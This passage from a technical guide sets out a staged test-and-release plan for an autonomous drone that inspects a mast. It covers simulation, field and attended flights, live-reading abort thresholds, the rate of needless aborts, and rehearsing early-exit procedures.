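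These documents make a much stronger case for remote supervision than for unattended flight. The aircraft and procedures they describe also have long track records, and a first-time operator can't make up for the lack of one by adding a simulator.

### Staged release for the mast mission

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) recommends increasingly realistic tests before deployment. The stages below apply this advice to the mast. The numbers are judgements, and an operator with a heavier drone or a busier site should raise them.

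| Stage | Conditions for starting | Limits | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Written pass conditions, dated site model | None | 300 clean random runs, all fault tests passed, plan frozen |
| 2. Empty field | Stage 1 complete, pilot at the controls | Wind below 5 m/s, nobody nearby | 20 clean take-offs; takeover, lost link, low battery and lost GPS all handled correctly |
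| 3. Attended flight at the mast | Site check that day, pilot and an observer with a clear view of the mast | Wind below 5 m/s, first flights 20 m from the mast | 30 clean flights on different days, logs within the agreed limits |
| 4. Remote supervision | Authority's approval, radio link measured along the route | One drone per pilot, wind below 5 m/s | 300 clean hours with this type of drone and mission |
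| 5. Unattended flight | Legal permission, automatic abort, separate shutdown system, closed area | Wind below 4 m/s, site check that day | Review after every abort |

A netted cage can be used to check take-off and takeover, but it is too small for the mast route. In the field, the operator can fly the same route around an imaginary mast. A short script should shift every waypoint by the same offset and confirm that nothing else has changed. The 20 m version for the first flights at the mast is a different plan, so it needs its own rehearsal.

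Thirty clean flights at the mast show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%. They are mainly for checking the simulator against the real site in different winds. The 300 hours of remote supervision take about 1,500 missions, so an operator with one mast may never reach stage 5. This matters little, because supervising a flight takes one person about 12 minutes. Unattended flight makes more sense for a company with hundreds of masts.

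Any change that calls for a new rehearsal returns the mission to stage 1. After that, a new plan needs at least one attended flight, and new firmware needs flights in the empty field. An abort that nobody can explain returns the mission to attended flight.

The site check has to be recent. When two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona, a scan less than three hours old was already out of date. For a docked drone, a remote worker can compare the site model with new photographs taken from a safe distance, and the mast's owner can confirm that no work is under way.

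### When the drone should turn back

Simulations test a plan only within the range of conditions they cover, so the drone should abort when a live reading leaves that range. For example, if the mast plan, with its stop at the mast cut to two minutes, passed in simulated winds up to 8 m/s, the drone should abort when it measures a stronger wind.

| Live reading | Abort when |
|---|---|
| Estimated wind | Above 7 m/s |
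| Energy used on reaching the mast | More than 3 Wh above the prediction for that wind |
| Reported position error | Above 1.5 m |
| Distance from the planned path | Above 2 m |
| Radio link | Lost for 10 seconds |

An unattended flight starts only in wind below 4 m/s, so the wind can rise somewhat during the flight before reaching the 7 m/s limit for aborting. The energy rule uses the prediction for the actual wind because how much energy use is normal depends on the wind. Using 28 Wh to reach the mast may be normal in a strong headwind, but in light wind, where the simulation predicts 19 Wh, it could mean a damaged propeller or a worn battery.

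Limits that are too tight cause needless aborts. If each of the five readings independently crosses its limit on 5% of normal flights, 23% of normal flights will end early. To keep the total at 5%, each limit should trigger on about 1% of normal flights. The operator can set the limits from the simulations and adjust them during attended flights, but should never loosen one just to finish a job.

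The wind, battery and position readings could all be normal until the drone hits a new guy wire, so the abort rules don't replace the site check.

Ordinary code on the drone should apply the rules, because a lost link or a slow language model must not delay the response. This code should only be able to start the rehearsed exit. Near the mast, that means moving straight away from it and clear of the wires before turning for home. If the drone has lost its position, it can't follow that route safely, and the autopilot's failsafe has to take over.

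The procedures for ending a mission early need testing as much as the mission itself does. The operator can trigger an abort halfway out, at each of the four viewpoints, at the three corners between them, and halfway home. Testing these nine points in three different winds takes 27 runs, or two and a quarter hours.
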